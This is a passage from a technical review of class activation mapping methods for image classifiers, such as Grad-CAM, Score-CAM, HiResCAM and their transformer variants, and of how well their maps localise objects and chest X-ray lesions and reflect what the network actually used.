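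Selvaraju and colleagues compared several kinds of map with occlusion maps over 2,510 images. The average rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Even the highest of these is weak, so a map made with one backward pass can't simply replace an occlusion map, which takes hundreds of forward passes. Occlusion has problems of its own, so the disagreement doesn't show which map is wrong.

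### Where Grad-CAM can be used

Grad-CAM needs only a convolutional layer and a differentiable output, which explains much of its popularity. It works on an existing network without retraining, and the output doesn't have to be a class score. Selvaraju and colleagues used the log probability of the caption for a system that writes captions, and the score of one answer for a system that answers questions about pictures. When the question was about the colour of a fire hydrant, the map highlighted the red lower part for the answer "red", the yellow cap for "yellow" and the whole hydrant for "yellow and red".

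We can also choose an earlier layer, but the maps get worse. Selvaraju and colleagues explain that the last convolutional layers respond to meaningful parts of objects and keep their positions, whereas earlier layers respond to small local features such as edges. A filter for vertical edges may respond to the cat, the dog and the door frame, and a single weight for its whole feature map can't separate them.

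The colours of a map don't show how high the class score was. Software usually rescales each map to a fixed range, so a class that the network considers extremely unlikely can have a map as bright as that of the top-scoring class. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a boxer dog and a cat too slightly for a person to notice, and VGG-16 then classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell to about $10^{-20}$, yet the Grad-CAM maps for the two animals still marked them correctly. Selvaraju and colleagues take this as evidence that the method is robust.

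### Guided Grad-CAM

A Grad-CAM map may show that the network used the cat for its "tiger cat" score, but the grid is too coarse to show whether the stripes or the ears mattered. Guided Grad-CAM tries to add this detail. It enlarges the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map. The product is zero wherever the Grad-CAM map is zero, so the dog disappears and the fine lines on the cat remain.

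Selvaraju and colleagues tested this on photographs that contained two kinds of object. They showed 43 online workers maps for one of the two and asked which object each map depicted. The workers were right 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation alone and 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM. Multiplying deconvolution maps by Grad-CAM also raised the figure, from 53.33% to 61.23%, so the coarse map adds information about the class.

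The experiment doesn't show that the network used the fine lines as evidence for the class. Selvaraju and colleagues say that Guided Grad-CAM identifies important features such as stripes and pointed ears. But if guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the photograph, as Nie and colleagues argued, the stripes may appear only because the cat has stripes. So Guided Grad-CAM is no more reliable than Grad-CAM for finding the region that mattered, and it isn't a good guide to which details in that region the network used.

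### How the successors choose their weights

Most later methods keep the weighted sum of feature maps and change the weights. In the table below, $g_k$ is again the gradient of the class score, all sums run over the cells of feature map $k$, and the computation listed is for one image and one class.

| Method | Weight of feature map $k$ | Defect it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | $\sum \dfrac{\text{ReLU}(g_k)}{2 + g_k \sum A_k}$ | Small objects fade when there are several | One forward and one backward pass |
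| XGrad-CAM | $\sum \dfrac{A_k}{\sum A_k}\, g_k$ | The average includes cells where the pattern is absent | One forward and one backward pass |
| Score-CAM | Class score when the feature map masks the image, minus a baseline, then a softmax over all $k$ | Gradients saturate or mislead | One forward pass per channel |
| Ablation-CAM | Relative fall in the class score when the feature map is set to zero | Gradients saturate or mislead | One forward pass per channel |
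| Eigen-CAM | Entry $k$ of the first principal direction of the activations | Maps go wrong when the classifier does | One forward pass |
| LayerCAM | $\text{ReLU}(g_k(x,y))$, separately for each cell | One weight per feature map works badly in earlier layers | One forward and one backward pass |

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (*Grad-CAM++*, 2017) noticed that Grad-CAM often misses some dogs in a picture of several, or covers only part of a single object. They explain this with an imaginary layer of 80 cells and three feature maps, which respond to regions of 15, 4 and 2 cells. If activations and gradients are 1 in these regions and 0 elsewhere, the Grad-CAM weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. The smallest region is then 13% as bright as the largest and would vanish at a threshold of 20%, even though each of its cells affects the score just as much.

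Ideally, the three weights would be equal. The formula in the table brings them closer together, at 0.88, 0.67 and 0.5, so the smallest region is now 57% as bright as the largest. This is the form of the formula for networks with only linear and ReLU layers, and it omits a factor that is the same for all feature maps. Chattopadhyay and colleagues derive their rule from CAM's equation for the class score, which is valid only for networks that end in global average pooling. The derivation therefore doesn't prove that the rule is right for other networks, though it gives a reason to try it on them.

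Grad-CAM++ departs from the exact answer even for a network with global average pooling. In the two-channel example, its weights are 1/3 and 1/5, so the bottom cells are 30% as bright as the top-left one, although they contribute only 25% as much to the score. Grad-CAM++ also uses only positive gradients, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues compare to deconvolution and guided backpropagation. A feature map that only lowers the class score therefore gets a weight of zero and can no longer cancel positive evidence at the same position. These changes may help the map cover whole objects, but they make it a less accurate account of the score.

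XGrad-CAM makes a smaller change. Its weights are meant to satisfy two axioms, sensitivity and conservation, according to *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024). *Cluster-CAM* (2023) gives the formula, which averages the gradients in proportion to the activations, so cells where the pattern is absent have no influence. In the earlier example, where the gradient for $A_1$ was 1 in the top left and −1 elsewhere, the weight is 1 instead of −0.5, and the evidence reappears in the map. If the network ends in global average pooling, all the gradients in a feature map are equal, so XGrad-CAM, like Grad-CAM, gives the class activation map up to a constant.

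### Weights without gradients

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, objected to using gradients at all. They masked an image of an animal with each of three feature maps, whose Grad-CAM weights were 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021, so that only the parts where the map was active stayed visible. The map with the highest weight, which covered the animal's head, raised the class score the least. They call this false confidence.

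Score-CAM sets the weight of each feature map by using it to mask the image. It enlarges the feature map to the size of the image, rescales it to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies the image by it. The network then computes a class score for the masked image, and the weight depends on how far this score exceeds that of a baseline image. Each feature map needs its own forward pass, so producing one Score-CAM map for the GoogLeNet variant with 1,024 channels takes more than a thousand passes.

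The map depends on whether we use the class score before the softmax or the probability after it. In a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat, Wang, Wang and colleagues found that the map for the cat also covered the dog when they used the score before the softmax. It covered only the cat when they used the probability, so they adopted that version. But hiding the dog lowers the score for "boxer", which raises the probability of "tiger cat", so some of the improved separation comes from evidence about the rival class.

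Wang, Wang and colleagues tested Score-CAM against other methods on 2,000 ImageNet images, using each method's map to hide half of the pixels. The network's confidence in the class fell by 31.5% on average with Score-CAM, less than with Grad-CAM (47.8%) or Grad-CAM++ (45.5%). This is weaker evidence for Score-CAM than it seems, because the test closely resembles the way Score-CAM chooses its weights. Both favour masks that keep the class score high. Opti-CAM, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues also describe, directly searches for the weights that make the masked image score as high as possible.

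Ablation-CAM sets feature maps inside the network to zero, without changing the image. If zeroing feature map $k$ lowers the class score from $S$ to $S_k$, the map's weight is $(S - S_k)/S$. In the two-channel example, removing $A_1$ lowers the score from 1.5 to 0.5 and removing $A_2$ lowers it to 1, so the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. These have the same ratio as CAM's weights only because both feature maps have a mean of 1. With global average pooling, the fall in the score is the channel's CAM weight times its mean activation. Ablation-CAM then multiplies by the activations again, so it exaggerates strongly active channels.

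*Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) calls Ablation-CAM simple and fast, whereas Taimeskhanov and colleagues group it with Score-CAM as a method that needs many forward passes. Both descriptions are reasonable. Ablation-CAM needs a pass for every channel, but each pass can start at the layer where the feature map was removed, while Score-CAM must start each pass from the input pixels.

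### Eigen-CAM and LayerCAM

Eigen-CAM (Bany Muhammad and Yeasin, 2020) computes its map from the last layer's activations alone, without using the class. It arranges the activations in a table with one row per position and one column per channel, finds the direction in activation space along which they are strongest overall (the first singular vector), and projects every position onto it. For the two-channel example, the rows are (4, 0), (0, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 2). The squared activations add up to 16 in the first channel and 8 in the second, and the two channels are never active together, so the direction is (1, 0) and the map is $A_1$. This map is the same for every class, including the one for which $A_1$ counts as negative evidence.

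Bany Muhammad and Yeasin see this as an advantage because, they argue, gradient-based methods assume the classifier is correct and produce distorted maps when it isn't. In one of their examples, VGG-16 classified a picture of a collie as "dogsled", and Eigen-CAM still marked the dog. Its maps also hardly changed on images altered to fool the network. But someone who wants to know why the network chose "dogsled" needs a map for that class, even if it looks wrong. Eigen-CAM shows where the last layer responds most strongly, but not what affected the output. The direction it uses also comes from a single picture, so it may not correspond to any concept a person could name.

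Grad-CAM produces poor maps from earlier layers, and LayerCAM makes the finer grids of those layers more useful. *An Open API Architecture to Discover the Trustworthy Explanation* (2024) describes LayerCAM as weighting the activation at each position by the positive gradient there. An edge filter that responds to both a cat and a door frame can then have a high weight on the cat and zero weight on the frame. Like Grad-CAM++, however, LayerCAM ignores negative gradients, so it can't show where a feature counted against the class.

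### What has to change for vision transformers

All these methods rely on a grid of activations in which each cell roughly describes the matching part of the image. Vision transformers, which have overtaken convolutional networks on many image tasks, don't guarantee this. A transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a vector called a token, which includes information about the patch's position. It also adds a class token that doesn't correspond to any patch. In every layer, each token collects information from all the others through a step called attention, and a small network then processes each token separately. Finally, a linear classifier takes only the class token as input.

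Grad-CAM can still run on such a network if we put the patch tokens back into a grid and treat each entry of the token vectors as a channel. An image 224 pixels wide with 16-pixel patches gives a 14 × 14 grid, like VGG's. But we have to take the tokens from before the last attention step, because after it the patch tokens no longer affect the class score and their gradients are zero. Even then, a bright cell doesn't necessarily mean that the patch at that position mattered. Attention can move information between distant patches from the first layer onwards, so a late token may contain evidence from elsewhere in the image.

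Attention rollout instead combines attention weights across layers to estimate how much information from each patch reaches the class token. It doesn't use the class score, so like Eigen-CAM it gives the same map for every class. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, consider attention maps only partial evidence of how a network reaches its decisions. They redesigned the transformer so that an equivalent of CAM would work exactly.

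They began with the fact that attention already computes a sum over patches. When the class token collects information, it receives

$$\sum_v s_v\,(v W_V + b_V),$$

where $v$ is a patch token, $s_v$ is the attention weight it gets, and $W_V$ and $b_V$ are learned. If each $v$ contained information from its own patch only, every term would be the contribution of one place in the image. In an ordinary transformer, the patch tokens have already exchanged information. The small network that processes the class token after each attention step is also nonlinear, so its output no longer splits into separate terms.

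The new design, the Hindered Transformer (HiT), removes both obstacles. Patch tokens don't attend to each other, and the class token skips the small network. The final class token is then a sum of contributions from every patch in every layer, plus constants that Jeanneret and colleagues spread evenly over the patches. Applying the linear classifier to each contribution gives a map whose values add up to the class score, as CAM's do. But the contributions aren't independent, because the attention weights come from a softmax over all the patches, so covering one patch changes the weights of the others.

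As with CAM, producing an exact map means changing the architecture, retraining the model and losing some accuracy. On ImageNet, the larger HiT model classified 75.0% of images correctly, compared with 81.1% for DeiT-B, a standard transformer. The smaller HiT model reached 71.4%, compared with 79.8% for its DeiT counterpart. Jeanneret and colleagues attribute the loss to the lack of communication between patches. In one version of the model, merging neighbouring tokens with a convolution instead of a simple average raised accuracy from 65.6% to 75.9% after the same amount of training. However, the convolution mixed information from different patches, which made the maps less exact.

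To compare HiT's own maps with Grad-CAM and attention rollout, Jeanneret and colleagues restored a blurred image piece by piece, starting with the parts each map ranked highest. A good map should make the class probability rise early, which gives a large area under the curve. On ImageNet, the area was 0.58 for HiT's own maps, 0.53 for Grad-CAM and 0.45 for rollout. On a data set of cats and dogs, HiT's maps and Grad-CAM tied at 0.60. All these maps explain the same HiT network, in which patches hardly mix, so we can't judge from the small gap how well Grad-CAM works on an ordinary transformer. Jeanneret and colleagues also found HiT's maps better than Grad-CAM and rollout maps for DeiT-B, but they first had to rescale the curves because the two networks' probabilities aren't directly comparable.

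## How well do the maps find objects and lesions?

Weakly supervised localisation means training a network on image labels alone and then using it to find objects. The supervision is weak because a label such as "train" doesn't give the object's position. To locate the object, we draw a box around the region of the heat map above a chosen threshold. Researchers could then score the maps by comparing these boxes with hand-drawn ones, and for several years such scores were the main evidence that the maps worked.

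The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A box normally counts as correct if its IoU with the hand-drawn box is at least 0.5. Two boxes of the same size must share two thirds of their area to reach that threshold. If a map marks only a dog's head, and the head fills a quarter of the dog's box, the IoU is 0.25 and the box counts as wrong.

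### Early results

In ImageNet's localisation task, a system makes up to five guesses per picture, each with a class and a box. The top-5 error is the share of pictures for which no guess gets both right. Zhou and colleagues applied CAM to a GoogLeNet and reported an error of 37.1% on the test set, compared with 26.7% for a GoogLeNet trained on hand-drawn boxes. CAM's error was close to the 34.2% of an AlexNet trained on boxes, but AlexNet was an older and weaker network.

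The 37.1% error also depended on how they used the five guesses. They drew a tight and a loose box for each of the two most likely classes and a loose box for the third. They chose this rule because it improved results on the validation pictures, which come with boxes, so the method did use some location information. With one box per class, the error was 42.9%.

Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with earlier methods on the validation set, using versions of VGG-16. The table gives errors for a single guess. The last column can be calculated from the other two, because a guess can be right only if its class is right.

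| Method | Localisation error | Classification error | Correct boxes among correctly classified pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient (backpropagation) | 61.12% | 30.38% | 56% |
| CAM | 57.20% | 33.40% | 64% |
| Grad-CAM | 56.51% | 30.38% | 62% |

Grad-CAM has the lowest localisation error with one guess, but only because its network classifies more pictures correctly than CAM's modified network. When the class is right, CAM's boxes are right slightly more often. CAM also has a lower error with five guesses (45.14% against 46.41%). The methods used different thresholds, 20% of the map's maximum for CAM and 15% for Grad-CAM. Both improve on the plain gradient, but these figures don't establish that Grad-CAM locates objects better than CAM.

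Zhou and colleagues also drew boxes on CUB, a collection of bird photographs. The boxes located the bird correctly in 41.0% of the pictures, compared with 5.5% by chance.

The pointing game uses the brightest point of the map instead of a box. It counts a hit if that point lies on an object of the right class, so a map that marks only a dog's head can still score a hit. Selvaraju and colleagues added a test of whether a method rejects classes absent from the picture. They made maps for the network's five most likely classes and also counted a hit when the map for an absent class stayed below a threshold. On this combined measure, Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and c-MWP, another method that works backwards from the class score, scored 60.30%.

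### What remained after a fair comparison

CAM often marks only the most distinctive part of an object, which makes its boxes too small. Later methods were designed to spread the map over the rest of the object. Hide-and-Seek, for example, removes random patches from the training pictures so that the network can't depend on one part, and ACoL erases the strongest region so that a second output has to use what is left. By 2019, the best reported accuracy for a single guess had risen from CAM's 49.4% to 62.3% on the birds and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet.

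Choe, Oh and colleagues checked this progress in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* and found that almost none of it held up. One problem was that researchers had chosen their thresholds in different ways. Some kept CAM's 20%, one group used 15%, another searched a grid of values, and the Hide-and-Seek researchers chose theirs by "observing a few qualitative results". A method that spreads the map produces larger boxes at a fixed threshold, so it can appear to improve on CAM when lowering CAM's threshold would have had much the same effect. Several groups had also chosen other settings based on their results on the test pictures. All these choices used information about where the objects were, and the amount used differed from paper to paper.

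Choe and colleagues therefore gave every method the same small set of pictures with known object positions to choose its settings. They tried 30 random combinations of settings for each method on three networks and three data sets, which took about 9,000 GPU hours. They used the map for the correct class, so classification errors didn't count, and scored each method at its best threshold.

The comparison includes two simple baselines. The centre baseline puts a bright spot in the middle of every picture and uses no network. The few-shot baseline trains a network directly to mark objects, using the pictures that the other methods used for choosing settings. In the table, the ImageNet and bird columns give the percentage of correct boxes. The OpenImages column gives a score for individual pixels (average precision), because that data set has outlines of the objects.

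| Method | ImageNet | Birds | OpenImages | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre baseline | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 | 52.3 |
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 | 63.8 |
| Hide-and-Seek, the best of five later methods | 63.4 | 70.7 | 57.8 | 64.0 |
| Few-shot baseline | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 | 75.7 |

Three years of work had added 0.2 points to CAM, and three of the five later methods did worse than CAM on average. CAM itself was only 11.5 points better than a spot in the middle of the picture. This makes the early result on birds less impressive. Zhou and colleagues' 41.0% was far above chance, but people tend to put the bird in the middle of the photograph, and a central box of the right size is correct 59.7% of the time. (The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Choe and colleagues chose the best size for the central box and Zhou and colleagues used a fixed threshold.)

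The few-shot baseline also weakens the practical case for doing without boxes, because anyone who has a few boxes for tuning a map would usually do better to train on them. One or two annotated images per class were enough to beat CAM on the bird dataset and OpenImages. On ImageNet it took eight to ten per class, or thousands of boxes across its 1,000 classes.

Localisation is harder without any bounding boxes than in any of these tests. In *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) report a significant decline in performance when they select the network from class labels alone and the threshold from the image alone. Making these selections with automatically generated boxes gave much the same performance as using hand-drawn ones.

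Choe and colleagues also noticed that localisation was in many cases best before training had converged, while the network was still learning to classify. A network can therefore become better at classifying without becoming better at localising.

### Lesions on chest X-rays

Photographs usually show one large object near the centre, but a lesion can be small, faint or spread over several places. A doctor might also act on the area a map highlights.

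Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight kinds of attribution map on two public collections of chest X-rays, one with outlines of pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and the other with boxes around pneumonia. They treated each pixel's value in the map as a prediction of whether the pixel lies inside the marked region. For a given threshold, above which a pixel counts as highlighted, precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the region, and recall is the share of the region that is highlighted. They scored the maps by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises all thresholds in one number, with 1 as a perfect score.

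| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst attribution method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of all training and validation regions | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best attribution method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the finding | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The second row, the medical counterpart of the centre baseline, is a single map used for every patient, made by averaging the regions that people had marked on other X-rays. Only XRAI, which sums integrated gradients over segments of the image, was significantly better than this map. For pneumothorax, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation did not differ significantly from it, and the plain gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad were worse.

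Arun and colleagues also trained the same kind of network twice and compared the two sets of pneumothorax maps, using a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical images. XRAI's maps were the most alike, at 0.643, and SmoothGrad's were the least, at 0.176. Two U-Nets, networks trained to outline the lesion, reached 0.976. Such instability would worry clinicians, but it isn't necessarily a fault in the maps, because two networks can learn to use different evidence, and accurate maps of them would then differ.

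*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) measured how well radiologists locate findings, which Arun and colleagues had not done. Its data set, CheXlocalize, contains 234 validation and 668 test X-rays from Stanford with ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists with 18 and 27 years of experience outlined the findings as the reference. Three other radiologists independently marked the test images, and their agreement with the reference was the human benchmark.

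Saporta and colleagues compared seven methods with a human benchmark. Grad-CAM did best, but all seven differed significantly from the benchmark, according to the summary in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, a study of maps for glaucoma. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for small findings and findings with complex shapes. Grad-CAM's grid has a few hundred cells at most, so it can hardly follow such shapes. Grad-CAM also located findings better when the network was more confident.

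Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH X-rays and tested them on 520 of the findings in CheXlocalize. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference outline for 57.5% of findings with DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and for 38.1% with a vision transformer. Points marked by radiologists fell inside it for 88.8%. The comparison isn't quite even, because the radiologists were asked to mark the finding, while the networks were trained only to name it.

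Accuracy varies widely around the average, depending on the disease. The brightest point on DenseNet-121's map was inside the box for 96.4% of enlarged hearts in NIH images, but for only 5.3% of cases of pleural thickening in images from two hospitals in Hanoi.

Results for enlarged hearts may be weak evidence about the map, though, because the heart is always in roughly the same place. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, measured this effect by keeping the size of each map's box but shifting it, placing it at random or placing it in the centre. For each disease, he used whichever placement scored best as the control. On the NIH data, the control was right for every enlarged heart by one of his two overlap measures.

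For the other seven findings, he asked whether the original box beat the control in all three training runs, counting an IoU of 0.1 as correct. CAM passed for two findings and Grad-CAM for four. Radiologists on CheXlocalize passed for four to seven of the seven or eight findings that could be tested, depending on how he converted their outlines to boxes and which group he treated as the reference. So radiologists can pass the test, but even their scores depend on the procedure. The three benchmark radiologists also drew smaller regions than the two who made the reference, with a median of 68% of the area.

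Raising the threshold improved CAM's score at a loose IoU cutoff but lowered it at a stricter one. With the threshold at half of the map's range, CAM's boxes typically had 5.9 times the area of the radiologist's box. Raising it to 70% reduced this to 2.1 times. The share of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.1 rose from 52.7% to 58.8%, but the share reaching 0.5 fell from 14.1% to 7.1%.

Three-dimensional scans may be harder still. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025), a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from a 3D network without knowing which method had produced them. He judged that 37 highlighted the slice with the lesion and that none marked its core. Zero out of 150 is hard to interpret more favourably, even though the ratings come from one radiologist in a study presenting a rival method.

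### Why overlap can't measure faithfulness

A map can overlap poorly with the object and still be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the network computed. A faithful map will match the object only if the network uses the whole object and nothing else.

If a classifier recognises trains only by their tracks, an accurate map marks the tracks and has an IoU of 0 with the train. A map that marks exactly the train has an IoU of 1, so choosing a mapping method by overlap would mean choosing the wrong one. Similarly, if a network recognises dogs by their heads and the head fills a quarter of the dog's area, an accurate map has an IoU of 0.25. A method that spreads the colour over the body gets a higher score but is less accurate, because the network still relies on the head.

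Good overlap is just as inconclusive, because the centre baseline and the average lesion map both score well without using the classifier. Qiu built a more elaborate example by comparing each patch of an X-ray with the same position in 1,000 other X-rays and marking the patches that looked unusual. The comparison used a separate network that had never been given disease labels. On the NIH images, these maps were right for 50.4% of boxes on average across the eight diseases, again at an IoU of 0.1, compared with 48.4% for CAM and 53.3% for Grad-CAM. A map with no connection to the classifier can therefore score about as well as one computed from its weights, though the tests don't show that the methods are equivalent.

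Qiu then multiplied the unusualness map by the class map to make a combined map he calls PACE, which raised the figure to 59.8%, the highest of any map. But when he covered parts of the image and measured how the classifier's output changed, PACE matched the results less well than CAM or Grad-CAM. Qiu chose PACE's design using the same boxes he scored it on, so its advantage in overlap may be inflated. Occlusion is also an imperfect test of faithfulness. Still, the improvement in overlap came from information the classifier didn't have, so there was no reason to expect PACE to explain the classifier better.

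A classifier can be accurate without using the object, because test pictures often contain the same shortcuts as the training pictures. So even when the classifier is accurate, a map's overlap with the object is weak evidence that the map shows what the network used. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, maps of correct COVID-19 predictions highlighted the lower lungs, but the finer gradient maps also highlighted heart monitor wires, tubes and written annotations. These highlights would lower a map's score in any comparison with a radiologist's outline, even though the highlighted wires are the most useful part of the map if the network did use them.

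### What overlap does measure

Overlap measures how well a network, a mapping method and a threshold work together as an object detector, which is enough for some purposes. Zhou and colleagues cropped the bird photographs to the boxes from their maps and retrained the species classifier, which raised its accuracy from 63.0% to 67.8%. Hand-drawn boxes gave 70.5%. The map didn't need to be faithful for this use, as long as the crop contained the bird. For lesions, Arun and colleagues recommend a network trained for detection or segmentation instead of a map, and their results support this.

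If we have good evidence that a map is faithful to the network, its overlap with the annotated box also measures how closely the network's evidence coincides with the object. A low score then suggests that the network relies on the background or on a small part of the object. Without evidence that the map is faithful, a low score could also mean that the map is wrong, and comparing maps with more boxes won't distinguish the two explanations.

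Hospitals might also hope to use overlap to detect when a particular diagnosis is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested this idea on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and Hanoi. They divided the share of the map's total brightness that fell within the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupies, which doesn't require a radiologist's outline for each case. If 60% of the brightness lies in a region that covers 40% of the image, the ratio is 1.5. A uniform map has a ratio of 1. If sensible-looking maps accompany correct decisions, the ratio should be higher for true findings than for false alarms.

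For DenseNet-121, the median ratio was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every hospital, for both correct and wrong findings. A randomly chosen correct finding had a higher ratio than a randomly chosen wrong one 48% of the time at the NIH, 49% at Stanford and 62% in Hanoi (50% is chance). The network's confidence did better on the same measure, with 65%, 61% and 69%. Combining the ratio with confidence, using weights fitted at the NIH, didn't improve error detection at Stanford and made it worse in Hanoi. The NIH labels were extracted automatically from reports and contain mistakes, but radiologists had agreed on the labels at the other two hospitals.

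Chapagai and colleagues attribute the failure to how the maps work. For a network with global average pooling, the class activation map only spreads the class score over the image. A confident false positive comes from strong apparent evidence for the disease, and that evidence lies in the chest, as it does when the patient has the disease.

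## Can a map highlight places the network did not use?

A map can highlight places the network did not use. In Grad-CAM, this happens because one step averages the gradients over each feature map. Comparing maps with hand-drawn boxes can't reveal the error, because a box doesn't show which parts of the object the network used. Researchers have instead relied on algebra and on networks built so that part of the image has no connection to the output. Any highlighting on that part is a mistake, even if the map looks sensible.

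### Four cells are enough to show the fault

Consider a network whose last convolutional layer produces a single feature map $A$, and whose class score is a sum of the four cells weighted by $W$:

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The layer responds equally strongly in two corners, perhaps because the picture contains two cats. But the weights in the lower row are zero, so nothing there can affect the score of 4, which comes entirely from the top left.

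The gradient at each cell is that cell's weight. Grad-CAM averages the four gradients, which gives 0.5, and multiplies the whole feature map by the result:

$$L = 0.5 \cdot A = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Half of the colour is now on a cell that the network doesn't use. The values still happen to add up to 4, so checking the total against the score wouldn't reveal the mistake.

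A better weight wouldn't help either, because any method that gives each feature map a single weight can only produce a multiple of $A$ here, with both corners equally bright. These methods include Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, XGrad-CAM, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of these methods, describes Grad-CAM as a way to identify which feature maps locally support a score. The weight of 0.5 is reasonable for that purpose, but it is misleading to display the weighted feature map as a picture of the places that mattered.

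Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed leaving out the average. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same cell and only then adds up the feature maps:

$$H_c(x,y) = \sum_k g_k(x,y)\,A_k(x,y).$$

In the example, this gives

$$H = \begin{bmatrix} 1 \cdot 4 & 1 \cdot 0 \\ 0 \cdot 0 & 0 \cdot 4 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix},$$

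which is correct.

### When HiResCAM is exact

The proof covers networks that end in one fully connected layer. Such a layer has a separate weight for every cell of every feature map, so the class score is

$$S_c = \sum_{x,y}\sum_k W_k^c(x,y)\,A_k(x,y) + b_c,$$

where $b_c$ is a constant called the bias. The gradient of the score at a cell is the cell's weight, $g_k(x,y) = W_k^c(x,y)$. Substituting this into the formula for HiResCAM gives

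$$H_c(x,y) = \sum_k W_k^c(x,y)\,A_k(x,y), \qquad \sum_{x,y} H_c(x,y) = S_c - b_c.$$

Each value in the map is therefore exactly what that position added to the score. The bias is the same for every picture, so it doesn't belong to any position. Draelos and Carin compare this to explaining a regression $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ by listing the two terms.

The guarantee holds only at the last convolutional layer, and it fails if several fully connected layers follow, as in the original VGG-16, because the gradient then describes only the effect of small changes. HiResCAM may then miss a cell whose effect has saturated, or overstate a cell's effect. It still assigns zero to a cell with no connection to the output, since the gradient there is always zero. Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient-based method with a full guarantee for every architecture and layer.

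*Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (2026) applies HiResCAM to the last block of DINOv2, a vision transformer, which the proof doesn't cover. The paper scores the maps against outlines of lesions drawn by experts, but a map can overlap with the lesions even if the network did not use them.

In a network that ends in global average pooling, the gradients within each feature map are all equal, so HiResCAM gives the same map as CAM and Grad-CAM up to a constant. Draelos and Carin list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets as networks of this type. The averaging fault therefore doesn't affect Grad-CAM maps made from the last convolutional layer of a standard DenseNet-121, a network common in chest X-ray research. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree whatever layers follow the pooling, because a feature map can affect those layers only through its mean.

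*A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026), which turns computer programs into images and classifies them, found that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps looked strikingly similar on the network MobileNetV2. This is probably because MobileNetV2 normally averages its last feature maps. The paper attributes the similarity to the small size of those feature maps (7 × 7 cells), but the two methods disagree completely about the lower right corner of the 2 × 2 example, even though its maps are smaller.

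### How far apart the two maps are on photographs

To compare the methods on real images, Draelos and Carin had to remove the global average pooling from a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121. They replaced it with a new convolutional layer of 512 filters and one fully connected layer, then trained both networks on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with 20 object classes, using only the image labels.

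They measured the distance between each map and the true contributions of the positions. For HiResCAM the distance was necessarily 0, because its map consists of those contributions. For Grad-CAM the average distance per class ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, both with the ResNet. These distances measure how much Grad-CAM departs from the exact answer, but they add no evidence for HiResCAM beyond the proof.

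Grad-CAM nevertheless matched the objects slightly better than HiResCAM, so anyone choosing between them by overlap would have picked the one that misrepresents the network. Grad-CAM's mean IoU with the hand-drawn outlines was 31.8% on the ResNet and 29.4% on the DenseNet, compared with 29.1% and 28.9% for HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin had chosen the best threshold for each method, class and network, so a poor threshold doesn't explain the difference.

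People who look at the maps may well make the same choice. Draelos and Carin showed 42 online workers pairs of maps for 250 combinations of image and class, without naming the methods. Five workers answered each question. The table gives the percentage of answers that favoured each method for four of the classes. The remaining answers rated the two maps as similar.

| Class | Bigger: Grad-CAM | Bigger: HiResCAM | More focused on the object: Grad-CAM | More focused on the object: HiResCAM |
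|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 71 | 14 | 53 | 26 |
| Sofa | 67 | 27 | 80 | 13 |
| Train | 58 | 13 | 62 | 16 |
| Potted plant | 22 | 68 | 40 | 45 |

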